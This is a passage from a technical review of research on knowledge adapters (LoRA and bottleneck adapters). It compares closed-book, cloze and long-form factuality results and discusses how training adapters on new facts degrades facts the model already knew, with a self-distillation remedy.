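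The adapters trained without any article text came second on the open-book test and beat the article-trained adapters on the closed-book questions. But they were worse than the model with no adapter at filling in the blanks, by 0.132. They were trained only on eight answers, which may have made the model more likely to repeat one of those than to recall something else.

The closed-book column ranks the adapters in nearly the opposite order to the cloze probe, and the adapters that were given the least of the article score highest. Pulici and colleagues put this down to the familiar format, in which an adapter can gain credit for producing something shaped like an answer. This is a reason not to rely on closed-book questions alone. Most of the results in the last section come from questions of this kind, usually without a control adapter.

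Another set of adapters was trained on the text of one article and the questions from another. Their cloze recall rose by 0.056 on the article that supplied the text, but was no better than the base model's on the article that supplied the questions. So any facts these adapters held came from the text, and training on the questions mainly taught them how to answer.

Merging removed most of the facts here too, although open-book scores showed little of the loss. When Pulici and colleagues merged the adapters of 16 or more articles, the merged adapter kept 87–89% of the open-book gain but only 12–16% of the cloze gain. A single adapter trained on a whole collection of up to 32 articles kept 94% of the cloze gain.

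### Facts the base model lacks

Wikipedia is a poor test of whether an adapter adds new knowledge, because the base model was already trained on it. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*. They picked 150 films from a movie knowledge graph, wrote out each film's triples as short sentences, and trained one rank-8 LoRA per film on those sentences and eight questions. The base model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered none of the test questions correctly for 147 of the films.

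Adapters raised accuracy from 0.7% to 25.0% on questions with a single right answer, such as who directed a film. In a smaller test on 30 films, the film's own adapter scored 30.0%. An adapter for a different film scored 1.7%, the same as the base model, and a LoRA with random weights scored zero. Changing how a model answers can't give it a director's name it doesn't know, so this gain must come from stored facts. But the adapters still got about three questions in four wrong after training on a short list of facts.

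Exact matching, the score used here, can understate accuracy, whereas token F1 can overstate it. On questions about a film's tags, the adapters scored zero, although 85% of their answers contained a valid tag within a longer reply.

The facts about each film were also only in the adapter trained on that film. A program that chose another film's adapter by its similarity to the question often picked one for a closely related film, but that adapter did not contain the answer. A system built this way has to identify the exact film, for instance by matching its title.

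### Adapter and document together

In Tang and colleagues' tests, combining adapters with passages gave the highest average for every model. They conclude that the adapters mainly contribute knowledge of the document, which helps the model find and connect the relevant parts of the text. Pulici and colleagues' results suggest instead that the adapters mainly make the model better at answering from whatever text it has.

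Tang and colleagues did test for this. They trained one general adapter on 400 examples drawn from the training material for all the passages, and added it to the model alongside the right passages. It should have learned how to answer but little about any particular passage. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and test | Passages only | With the general adapter | With the passages' own adapters |
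|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 57.0 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 67.3 | 73.0 | 80.7 |

Tang and colleagues write that models still did worse with the general adapter than with the passages' own adapters. That is true in five of the six rows, though by only 0.3 points in the first. In the third row, the general adapter did 7.3 points better. Averaged over all six, the passages' own adapters added 9.6 points and the general adapter added 6.3, about two thirds as much. That figure is rough, because the share varies widely from row to row and each test had only 300 questions. It suggests that much of the gain from combining adapters with text does not depend on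 knowledge of the text, although the general adapter produced a much smaller share of the gain with Qwen2.5-7B.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They replaced all three retrieved passages with random, irrelevant ones and used the adapters trained on those passages. The model still did better with both the passages and the adapters than with the passages alone. Those adapters held nothing relevant to the questions, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model less easily distracted. Tang and colleagues present this as robustness to bad retrieval, which is a real benefit, but it comes from a change in the model's habits rather than from facts in the adapter.

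Back and colleagues compared the same options on the long texts of NarrativeQA and QuALITY. "Merged adapters" again means the three best-matching adapters for chunks of the story.

| What the model had | NarrativeQA, Llama-3.1-8B | NarrativeQA, Qwen3-8B | QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 33.81 | 35.22 | 70.20 | 72.89 |
| One adapter, no text | 27.05 | 25.78 | 42.42 | 44.10 |
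| Merged adapters, no text | 22.42 | 21.15 | 42.42 | 46.26 |
| Full text and one adapter | 35.39 | 32.34 | 64.12 | 67.49 |
| Full text and merged adapters | 38.78 | 37.23 | 69.22 | 76.26 |

Back and colleagues recommend using LoRA alongside the text. The merged adapters improved on the full text in three of these four columns, but on QuALITY with Llama-3.1-8B, the full text alone beat every combination they tried. Adding the single adapter lowered the score in three of the four columns.

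On NarrativeQA, the single adapter recalled more of the story than the merged adapters when the text was missing, but the merged adapters helped more when the text was provided. The same reversal occurred with all four models tested, including two smaller ones. If the adapters helped by supplying facts, the one that held more facts should have helped more. This is only a strong hint, though, because there was no control adapter trained on other stories, and a change in answer length could also affect the scores.

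The figures for one adapter combined with retrieved passages on QuALITY are best ignored. For all four models, they match to two decimal places the scores for the adapter alone, which suggests a mistake in the run or the table.

When the source text is available when the question is asked, the evidence favours putting it in the prompt. Someone who also wants an adapter could start with one general adapter, which needs training only once, and then test how much a separate adapter for each document adds.

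### Separating facts from habits

The first check is to test the model without the document, because a model with the document in its prompt can copy the answer. The score should also not depend on the answer's length. Recall works for fill-in-the-blank sentences, and a judge can decide whether longer answers contain the right fact.

The test should also use different wording from the training data. An adapter trained on questions can be tested with cloze sentences such as "Renholm was born in", which are also closer to what a model does in the middle of a biography. An adapter trained on triples or unfinished sentences can be tested with ordinary questions. The model still has to be able to handle the prompt. When Pulici and colleagues put 105 cloze sentences into the adapters' training template instead of the usual chat format, the adapted models returned nothing for 14 of them.

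A control adapter then shows how much of any remaining gain comes from habit. It needs the same rank, training format and number of steps as the adapter under test, but must be trained on similar documents that do not contain the tested facts. Several controls are needed because their scores vary. In Pulici and colleagues' open-book tests, single controls scored from 0.57 to 1.19 times as much as the document's own adapter, so the team averaged five. The team also recommends scoring the base model, the adapter and the controls with identical settings, having found four errors of its own that had produced clean but wrong results.

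These checks need many questions. On 30 articles with three blanks each, the cloze gain from each article's own adapter was 0.085, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.011 to 0.189). With 150 articles the gain was clear. Testers can learn more from each question by running the base model first and keeping mainly the facts it gets wrong, because a correct answer is not evidence that the adapter added a fact if the base model already had it.

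## What adapters have done to free-form text

An adapter can pass every check in the last section and still not improve a biography or a report, so researchers have to test longer text directly. Few have, and most of those measured how many words the text shared with a reference, not whether it was true. In the best experiment so far, from 2026, researchers trained a LoRA on Wikipedia articles and had the model write articles on the same subjects. Factual precision rose by four to five points.

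### Conversation with four topic adapters

Xu, Ishii and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-Free Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Response Generation with Adapters*, built a chat system called KnowExpert, which takes its facts from adapters instead of from a search. They wanted to avoid the delay of searching, which grows with the number of documents. The base model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, and the facts came from 117,495 articles that accompanied two sets of human conversations. Training had three stages:

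1. They trained a topic model to sort the articles into four clusters. Given a conversation, the topic model also produces four weights, which measure how closely the conversation matches each cluster.
2. They trained one bottleneck adapter per cluster on next-word prediction, for 50 passes, with GPT-2 frozen. To make the articles look more like conversation, they presented each sentence as one speaker's turn.
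3. They froze the adapters and retrained the whole of GPT-2 on the human conversations. At each layer, the model blends the four adapters' outputs according to the topic weights.

By the dimensions in the paper, each adapter has about 14 million weights, so the four together are about half the size of GPT-2.

Xu and colleagues compared KnowExpert with the same GPT-2 retrained without adapters on the conversations, and with KnowledGPT, a system that selects relevant sentences from supplied articles before it replies. Word overlap below is the token F1 between the generated reply and the reply a person gave. Variety is the number of distinct two-word sequences across all the replies, divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "Seen" topics also appear in the training conversations.

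| Measure | GPT-2 | KnowExpert | KnowledGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, seen topics | 17.0 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Word overlap, unseen topics | 16.3 | 16.7 | 20.5 |
| Word overlap, second set of conversations | 11.8 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Variety, seen topics | 21.1 | 27.9 | 36.2 |
| Variety, unseen topics | 16.8 | 21.2 | 23.8 |

Measured by overlap, the adapters closed about a third of the gap between GPT-2 and the retrieval system on seen topics and about a tenth on unseen ones. But overlap is a poor measure of truth in open conversation, where many different replies could be true. The gain in variety suggests that the replies had more content, or at least less stock phrasing, but variety would also rise if the model invented things.

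Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare pairs of replies. The workers found KnowExpert's reply more informative than GPT-2's in 57.7% of comparisons on seen topics and 59.3% on unseen ones. However, "informative" covered both how much new information a reply gave and whether it was true, so a reply with false claims could be rated above an accurate one that said less. A version of KnowExpert that used only the best-matching adapter won 64.5% of its comparisons on seen topics, although its word overlap was slightly lower.

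Xu and colleagues report that the replies "frequently raise an issue of factual correctness". In one example, a user mentions having seen orcs in games, and the model replies using each adapter alone. The adapter trained on a cluster about places produced the claim that orcs are native to the Italian peninsula. Another placed them in the Americas, and a third described them as a subgenre of "art games". Even the adapter for fiction, the closest match, wrongly described them as a subspecies of elves in the Warcraft games. With all four adapters blended, the model correctly described an orc as a fictional creature from Dungeons & Dragons.

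Each of these errors resembles the sentences in its cluster. The adapters clearly learned what text about places or fiction looks like, but it is much less clear that they learned facts about particular places or stories. The comparison with GPT-2 cannot settle this, because GPT-2 had neither the extra weights nor the 50 passes over encyclopedic text. An adapter trained on unrelated articles would have helped, but Xu and colleagues did not include one.

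### Replies that must match a database

*Injecting Domain Knowledge in Language Models for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Emelin, Bonadiman and colleagues, 2022) had a better test of truth than the previous study. It used conversations in which a system helps someone find a restaurant, hotel, tourist attraction or train. Each domain has a database, ranging from 594 facts about hotels to 39,592 about trains, so a program can check whether a reply is correct.

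The researchers turned each database entry into plain sentences, such as one giving the price range of a particular Pizza Hut. For each domain, they blanked out one detail at a time and trained bottleneck adapters to restore it. During this step they kept the base model frozen. It was BART-large, a version of BART, a 2019 model that reads one text and writes another. They then froze the adapters and retrained BART on the conversations, along with a small function that sets how much weight the adapter gets for each word. They tried combining BART and the adapter either in the internal vectors just before the model scores possible words or in the word scores themselves.

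The adapters restored about 98% of the blanked-out details for restaurants, hotels and attractions, and 93% for trains. Emelin and colleagues then tested the model on pairs of replies that differed in one detail, such as a digit in a phone number. BART preferred the correct reply 71–79% of the time, depending on the domain, and 81–94% of the time with the adapters. With untrained, random adapters the range was 70–80%, so the extra weights alone do not explain the gain.

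Finally, the model had to write the reply itself. The score averages the share of replies in which everything named is consistent with the database and the share that give at least as much of the requested information as the human reply did. These two rates are similar to precision and recall.

| Domain | BART alone | Random adapters | Trained, vectors combined | Trained, word scores combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
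| Restaurants | 54.7 | 0 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| Hotels | 44.3 | 47.0 | 55.9 | 12.6 |
| Trains | 38.2 | 28.2 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| All four domains | 54.2 | Not reported | 62.3 | 61.4 |

The zero comes from a failed training run, and Emelin and colleagues suspect that instability also caused the 12.6. With swings that large, a difference of a few points may mean little, such as the one on attractions, where the trained adapters scored 69–70 and the random ones 66. The gains on trains and the gain across all four domains are big enough to take seriously.

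The restaurant result is the most instructive. The adapter had stored 98.1% of the facts, and the model chose the correct reply about 10 percentage points more often with it than without it. But the replies the model wrote itself were no better, and they were clearly worse with one way of combining the adapter and the model. A model can therefore store and recognise a fact without being able to use it in a sentence.

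Emelin and colleagues also computed BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, which sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the database score. For restaurants, with word scores combined, BLEU rose from 12.59 to 12.69 while the database score fell by 8.7 points. For trains, with vectors combined, BLEU fell from 17.71 to 17.56 while the database score rose by 10.4 points. This is a good reason not to infer much from KnowExpert's overlap scores.

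The replies were short and covered a small, closed set of facts, and the study had no adapter trained on a scrambled database. Still, it is the strongest evidence from dialogue that an adapter's facts can appear in the text a model writes.

KG-Adapter, a 2024 method with a similar name, works differently. According to *Graph Machine Learning in the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), it inserts layers into a language model that exchange information between the text and a knowledge graph. Because these layers need the graph as an input, the method is closer to retrieving facts than to storing them in the model. *Large Language Models Meet Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering* (2025) groups it with question-answering methods, so KG-Adapter's results concern the correctness of answers rather than of whole pages of text.

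### Summaries, reports and advice

No published study seems to have trained an adapter on facts and then checked the truth of its summaries, reports or medical answers claim by claim. Fichtl and colleagues found one adapter paper on summarising, published in 2023 and about clinical conversations. Work on long documents usually isn't relevant. Back and colleagues, for example, trained their adapters on whole stories but scored answers to questions about the stories.

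The closest evidence is an audit of a model that advises students. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, trained a rank-16 LoRA on Mistral-7B-Instruct using 2,274 conversations about studying abroad, all written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an older Google model. Hosen later revised the paper, withdrawing two claims about the training and adding a comparison with the base model on 50 prompts that were not in the training data.

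Hosen had a Claude model rate each answer's accuracy from 0 to 3 without telling it which model wrote the answer. The ratings differed on 18 prompts, and the base model scored higher on 16 of them. The average rating fell from 2.14 without the LoRA to 1.74 with it. The judge rated the base model's answer better overall on 23 prompts and the LoRA's on 9, with 18 ties.

Hosen then took the most sensitive of the disputed prompts and checked the claims against government and university sources. In four cases the LoRA model had made a confident error that the base model avoided:

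- It told international students in Australia that they could join Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after six months. They generally cannot, and their visa requires private cover.
- It gave the wrong entrance test for Harvard Medical School.
- It explained how to apply for an undergraduate medical degree at Stanford, which does not offer one.
- It listed scholarships for Brazilian students in Bangladesh that do not appear to exist.

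Hosen looked only at cases where the judge had already found a difference, mostly in the base model's favour, and did not check every claim in the 100 answers, so the count of four is not an error rate. The ratings over all 50 prompts are a better summary, though they come from one judge model in one pass.

The overlap measures would have led to the opposite conclusion. ROUGE-L, which counts matching word sequences, rose from 0.194 to 0.213, and BERTScore, which compares meanings, rose from 0.098 to 0.161. The reference answers also came from Gemini, so the LoRA had only become better at sounding like Gemini.

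The adapter had also learned Gemini's mistakes. One training answer stated that students might qualify for Medicare after 12 months in Australia, and Hosen found training examples with the same kind of error for each of the other three cases. In a random sample of 40 training answers, 11 contained a clearly false claim, or 16 counting less certain cases. In the terms used earlier, the adapter was fairly faithful to its training text but not truthful.

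Hosen blames the data rather than the method, which is plausible given the match between the errors. But Hosen did not test prompts whose related training answers were all correct, so the fine-tuning itself may have made the model more likely to make things up, an effect that the next section examines. Refusals do not explain the result, because the base model declined or hedged on only two of the 50 prompts and the LoRA model on one.

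### Wikipedia articles, scored claim by claim

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether training methods that protect personal data make models less truthful. They used an ordinary LoRA as a comparison, and that comparison is also the best available test of a knowledge adapter on long text.

Ramesh and colleagues started with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that was trained on no text from after 2020. They collected 355 newer Wikipedia articles, 231 on science and 124 on AI, including ones on DALL-E and DeepSeek. They mixed these with 20,000 randomly chosen articles and trained a rank-4 LoRA for 15 passes to write each article from its title. Then they had the model write several versions of each of the 355 newer articles from its title.

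They scored the results with FActScore, using the real Wikipedia article as the reference, after Core had removed repeated and trivial claims. They also trained a control adapter on older Wikipedia articles only. The table gives the percentage of claims that the reference supported:

| Topics | GPT-J alone | Control LoRA | LoRA trained on the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.9 | 30.3 | 37.7 |
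| Science | 52.1 | 52.6 | 56.1 |

The control adapter makes this result convincing. Jiang and colleagues showed that a LoRA can add more than 20 points to FActScore through style alone, but here Wikipedia's style added nothing on science and lowered the score by 2.6 points on AI. The LoRA trained on the articles scored 7.4 points above the control on AI and 3.5 above it on science, so most of that difference must come from the articles' content.

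The privacy experiments support this. Ramesh and colleagues trained more LoRAs on the same articles with differential privacy, which limits how much any one passage can affect the weights and adds random noise during training. These LoRAs scored 31.6 and 33.8 on AI, depending on the amount of noise, and about 53.5 on science, so most of the gain disappeared when the adapter could not learn much from any single passage. The private runs also used much larger batches and a different LoRA scaling, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

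The gain is small, however. Even after the model had trained on each article 15 times, about 62% of its claims on AI topics had no support in the reference article, though some of those claims may be true. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of supported claims on AI topics also overlap, at 33.2% to 42.0% for the LoRA and 28.4% to 37.5% for GPT-J alone. The difference is more reliable than the overlap suggests because both models wrote about the same topics, but the true gain could be well below five points.

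Without an adapter, GPT-J scores 32.9% on AI topics, which is surprisingly high because it could not have known about most of them. Some of the articles cover older subjects, such as Alibaba Group and GPT-2, and some claims are easy to guess from a title, since anything called a "language model" probably generates text. Tests of an adapter should therefore measure its gain from the base model's score, not from zero.

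The automatic checker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model for the job. Ramesh and colleagues had five computer science graduate students check claims from 30 AI topics, and the checker's agreement with them on whether the source supported a claim was only 0.23 to 0.49, where 0 is chance. On the better-scoring topics, the students found support for 54% of the ordinary LoRA's claims and 32% of a private LoRA's. They did not rate GPT-J's own articles, so only the automatic checker's scores support the gain over the base model. Those scores also measure only precision, not whether the LoRA's articles covered more of what the real ones contain. A tester could measure that by splitting the real articles into claims too.

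Many developers judge whether training has worked by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each word of a text. On science topics, the private LoRAs often had lower perplexity than the ordinary LoRA, but their articles were less factual. As in the Dante example, an adapter can get better at predicting a text without learning its facts.

Ramesh and colleagues were not trying to get as many facts as possible into the adapter. They used a low rank and trained on the original wording of each article, though earlier experiments suggest that the adapter would have learned more from many rewritten versions. Their gain of four to five points is best read as what a simple training method achieves.

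### Text that is more accurate because it claims less

Some adapters make a model's text more accurate without teaching it any facts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found one while building a detector for invented names, dates and citations. The detector is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors as it writes and estimates the chance that each token belongs to something invented. Training a LoRA together with the probe made detection more accurate. It also made the model's text more accurate, although the training data only marked which details were invented and did not supply the right ones.

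Some of these LoRAs also changed how the model wrote. Asked to name a referee, Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. With the LoRA, it still gave a wrong name but added that it could not confirm it. Asked to solve the anagram "O UGLY NINE", the model alone answered "Lynyrd Skynyrd", which does not fit the letters, but with the LoRA it said that it could not solve it. For a woman with mania shortly after giving birth, the model alone recommended specific drug doses, including a lithium dose that was too low, and was not cautious enough about breastfeeding. With the LoRA, it left out the doses and warned about breastfeeding, which made the answer safer but less informative for a doctor.

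Obeso and colleagues present these as anecdotes. They saw the change only when the probe read the model's last layer and training only lightly constrained the LoRA to preserve the model's behaviour. In their main experiments, where the probe read a slightly earlier layer, such light constraints lowered the model's performance. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers to the original's only 33–36% of the time, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 70.9% to between 63.4% and 67.6%. A stronger constraint restored both figures and kept nearly all of the improvement in detection, but it works by keeping the model's output close to the original, so it would presumably also remove most of the extra caution.

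They also used the probe to enforce caution directly. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system stopped and declined whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold. The number of right answers follows from two reported figures:

$$\text{share right} = \text{share attempted} \times \text{accuracy on attempted questions}$$

For Llama-3.3-70B, this works out as follows for every 1,000 questions:

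| System | Attempted | Accuracy on those | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 761 | 27.9% | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 191 | 50.4% | 96 | 95 | 809 |

Accuracy on attempted questions nearly doubled. The number of wrong answers fell by more than 80%, and right answers fell by more than half. That might be a good trade for a medical reference, but the system gained no new knowledge.

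Methods that tune a model for factuality can have the same effect. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the LoRA with the highest precision on biographies averaged less than one supported claim per text. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trains models with 7 to 32 billion weights for recall as well as precision, but it updates all of the weights, so it is not evidence about adapters.

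Dwivedi and Mishra (2025), in *AutoRAG-LoRA*, report one of the larger improvements from an adapter, but the evidence is weak. They trained a rank-8 LoRA to keep Mistral-7B's answers close to retrieved passages, and the share of answers flagged as hallucinations fell from 35.4% to 18.9%. The flags came from a classifier they had trained themselves, which also picked out the answers that the LoRA was trained to correct, so the LoRA may have learned to produce answers that the classifier doesn't flag. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, which they had also used to choose their training settings. No human checked the answers, although GPT-4 preferred them to the base model's in 54.5% of comparisons.

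A tester can check whether an adapter has added knowledge or only made the model more cautious by counting supported claims per prompt, with a declined prompt counted as zero, as well as looking at the percentage. An adapter that has added facts should raise the count, at least on the subjects it was trained on. One that has only made the model more cautious will reduce unsupported claims and leave the number of supported claims about the same, or reduce it, as in the SimpleQA figures.

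It also helps to test subjects that were not in the training documents. Caution should carry over to those subjects, whereas new facts should help only on subjects the documents covered. An adapter that raises precision by six points on its own subjects and by five points on unrelated ones has probably learned little besides caution. Control adapters, like the one Ramesh and colleagues used, allow the same comparison by changing the training documents instead of the test subjects.

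Comparing the adapter with a prompt takes less compute. The tester can ask the base model, without an adapter, to state only what it is sure of. If this gives the same precision and the same number of supported claims, the adapter was not worth training. For short questions, the tester can instead require an answer every time, so that the model cannot decline and the test measures only what it can recall.

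### The size of the tested models

All of these models are small by the standards of 2026. GPT-2 has 117 million weights, BART-large about 400 million, GPT-J 6 billion and Mistral-7B about 7 billion. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion, more than 5,000 times as many as KnowExpert's GPT-2. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their sizes. The largest model in this section is Llama-3.3-70B, but the evidence about its longer text is a handful of examples.

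The results may not carry over to larger models, partly because larger models already hold more of the facts. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had already stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts, so an adapter trained on popular Wikipedia articles would add little, though it might make stored facts easier to recall. An adapter is more likely to help a 2026 model with private documents, recent events and obscure subjects. GPT-J's gain on AI topics, most of which were new to it, is a better guide to those cases than its gain on science.

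A stronger model might also make better use of an adapter's knowledge, by connecting a learned fact to the rest of a paragraph or recognising that it conflicts with something else. Tests on small models provide little evidence either way. In Tang and colleagues' news tests, on models with up to 7 billion weights, the largest model did not gain the most from its adapters, but that result is not a safe guide to a model a hundred times larger.

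Chat training matters as well as size. GPT-J's developers trained it only to continue text, so it will write an article about any title, including subjects it has never encountered. Many 2026 models would decline or ask for a source. An adapter might help such a model write about a subject it would otherwise have refused, but a score like FActScore would not reflect that benefit because it leaves out refusals. The adapter might equally make the model decline less often, as FAITH's training did, without supplying the facts it lacks.

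## Errors about other facts after an adapter is trained

Training an adapter on new facts can make a model wrong about facts it previously got right. For example, a model trained on facts about a thousand chemists may put Milan in the wrong country, answer questions it used to decline, or do worse at arithmetic. Questions about the training documents won't reveal these problems, so a tester also has to ask about other things before and after training. Researchers first measured the effect in ordinary fine-tuning, and several later studies found it with LoRA too.

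### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

To measure the damage, a tester needs a record of what the model knew beforehand. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, made one for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using short questions built from Wikidata triples. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For every prompt they took the model's most likely answer and also drew 16 answers at random from its probabilities. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

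| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some random draws were | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

Researchers fine-tuned a language model on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts unknown to the model, then tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its test accuracy was usually best after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. By 50 passes the model had learned all the facts in the training set, and the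 more unknown facts the set contained, the lower its test accuracy was.

A straight line describes the relationship fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |*D*| is the size of the training set, and the two *N*s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula predicts 40.6% once the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned both halves. On seven kinds of relation that were missing from the training set, the slopes were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs.

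The damage was greatest when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but it's little use for a knowledge adapter, because training ends before the model has learned the facts the adapter is for.

### Why new facts damage old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models to find the cause. They retrained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. They tested it on highly known facts of the same kinds that were not in the training data.

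In the first pass or two, the model learned the question format and got 93% of the held-out facts right. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%, and then levelled off. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy on the held-out ones stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning by itself did no harm. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way, ending at 85–86% with new facts in the training set and 95–97% without them. Accuracy fell further, by 18 to 19 points, on facts that these two models had known only some of the time.

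Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for these errors. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. The model might run out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. Or the new facts might interfere with old facts about similar things.

To test whether these errors came from a shortage of capacity or a habit of always answering, researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Half of the experiment used names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other half used random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both halves. With a million invented facts, its score on real places fell by 39 points after training on the name-like places and by at most 4 after training on the codes. Either cause should have done similar damage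 with both kinds of name.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of code. At 10,000 facts, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the mixtures, and 10.3 for the fully name-like names. The loss was larger for kinds of name whose internal vectors in the base model were more similar to those of real cities, and this similarity can be measured before training.

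Their mathematical account treats the model's memory as one large matrix. Each subject *x* has a vector *k*ₓ, called its key, and each possible answer *y* has a vector *u*ᵧ. The model gives whichever answer has the highest score for that subject. One training step on a new fact, with subject *j* and answer *a*, changes the score of answer *y* for an old subject *h* by

$$\delta_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle \cdot \langle k_j,\; k_h\rangle$$

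where η is the learning rate and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys, and it decides which old facts feel the change.

Suppose that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of "Greece" by 3 for Bergadena. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, the score of "Greece" rises by 2.1 for Milan. If "Italy" was ahead by only 2, the model now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, the score would rise by only 0.3, and the model would still answer "Italy". This also explains why facts the model recalled unreliably were lost first, since their correct answers had only a small lead. This simplified account can predict the order in which facts are lost but not the exact amount of damage.

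If adapters cause errors about subjects whose names resemble those in the training data, an adapter trained on biographies is riskier than one trained on a parts catalogue full of serial numbers, because people's names resemble each other. The model would give wrong answers about things of the same kind as the training subjects. Someone who trains an adapter on new chemists should therefore retest the model on chemists it already knew, as well as on general knowledge.

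### Does freezing the base model protect old facts?

Most knowledge adapters leave the base model's weights frozen, which might seem to rule out forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues did most of their work by retraining the weights themselves, but they also tried LoRA on the 1.5-billion-weight model:

| What training changed | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 78.0% | 94.6% |
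| LoRA, rank 16 | 81.4% | about 95% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Feed-forward weights only | 78.2% | 94.1% |
| Attention weights only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Freezing the base model helped only a little, and LoRA at rank 64 still lost about 10 points from the 93% peak. The frozen weights don't change, so switching the adapter off brings back the old answers. But while the adapter is on, the model uses the sum of the old matrix and the adapter's correction for every question, so the correction can change answers about any subject.

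Training only the attention weights preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. The method is therefore useful for teaching a model a format, but useless for a knowledge adapter. Attention-only LoRAs are not necessarily safe, however. In two studies from September 2026, described below, they did learn facts, and in one of the studies they did a great deal of damage.

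In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), Pletenev, Marina and colleagues sorted 21,036 questions from DBpedia by whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct knew the answers, much as Gekhman and colleagues had. They then trained rank-1 LoRAs on the model's feed-forward layers, using between 1 and 3,000 facts it didn't know, and asked it all the questions again. The column of lost facts below counts how many of 2,732 facts the model went from always getting right to never getting right. The last column counts the different answers the model gave over ten rounds of the questions.

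| New facts in training | Questions declined | Known facts lost | Different answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,189 | | 48,136 |
| 1 | 758 | 5 | 48,084 |
| 10 | 0 | 409 | 22,804 |
| 50 | 0 | 392 | 37,394 |
| 100 | 1 | 314 | 49,403 |
| 500, plus 500 known facts | 1 | 802 | 48,446 |

Training on ten facts did more harm than training on a hundred. After training on ten, the model answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. The most common answer before training, "Animalia", had come up 661 times. With so few examples, the adapter seems to have learned a handful of answers to give to almost any question. The learning rate was also five times that of some of the later LoRA studies, and a lower rate might have done less damage. A tester can easily spot this failure by counting how many different answers the model gives, because one name will keep turning up in replies to unrelated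 questions.

Mixing known facts into the training data helped somewhat. With 3,000 new facts, the share of facts that the model knew less well afterwards was 23.5%. Adding one known fact for each new one reduced it to 20.2%, and adding ten reduced it to 14.9%, but with ten the adapter learned only 48% of the new facts. Rewording is one of the best ways to get facts into an adapter, and with ten rewordings of each new question the adapter learned 99% of them, but the share that got worse rose to 25.3%.

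### Holding the old answers in place

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation:

1. Train the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Save a frozen copy of it.
3. Continue training on known and new facts together, with a penalty whenever the model's word probabilities move away from the copy's.

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

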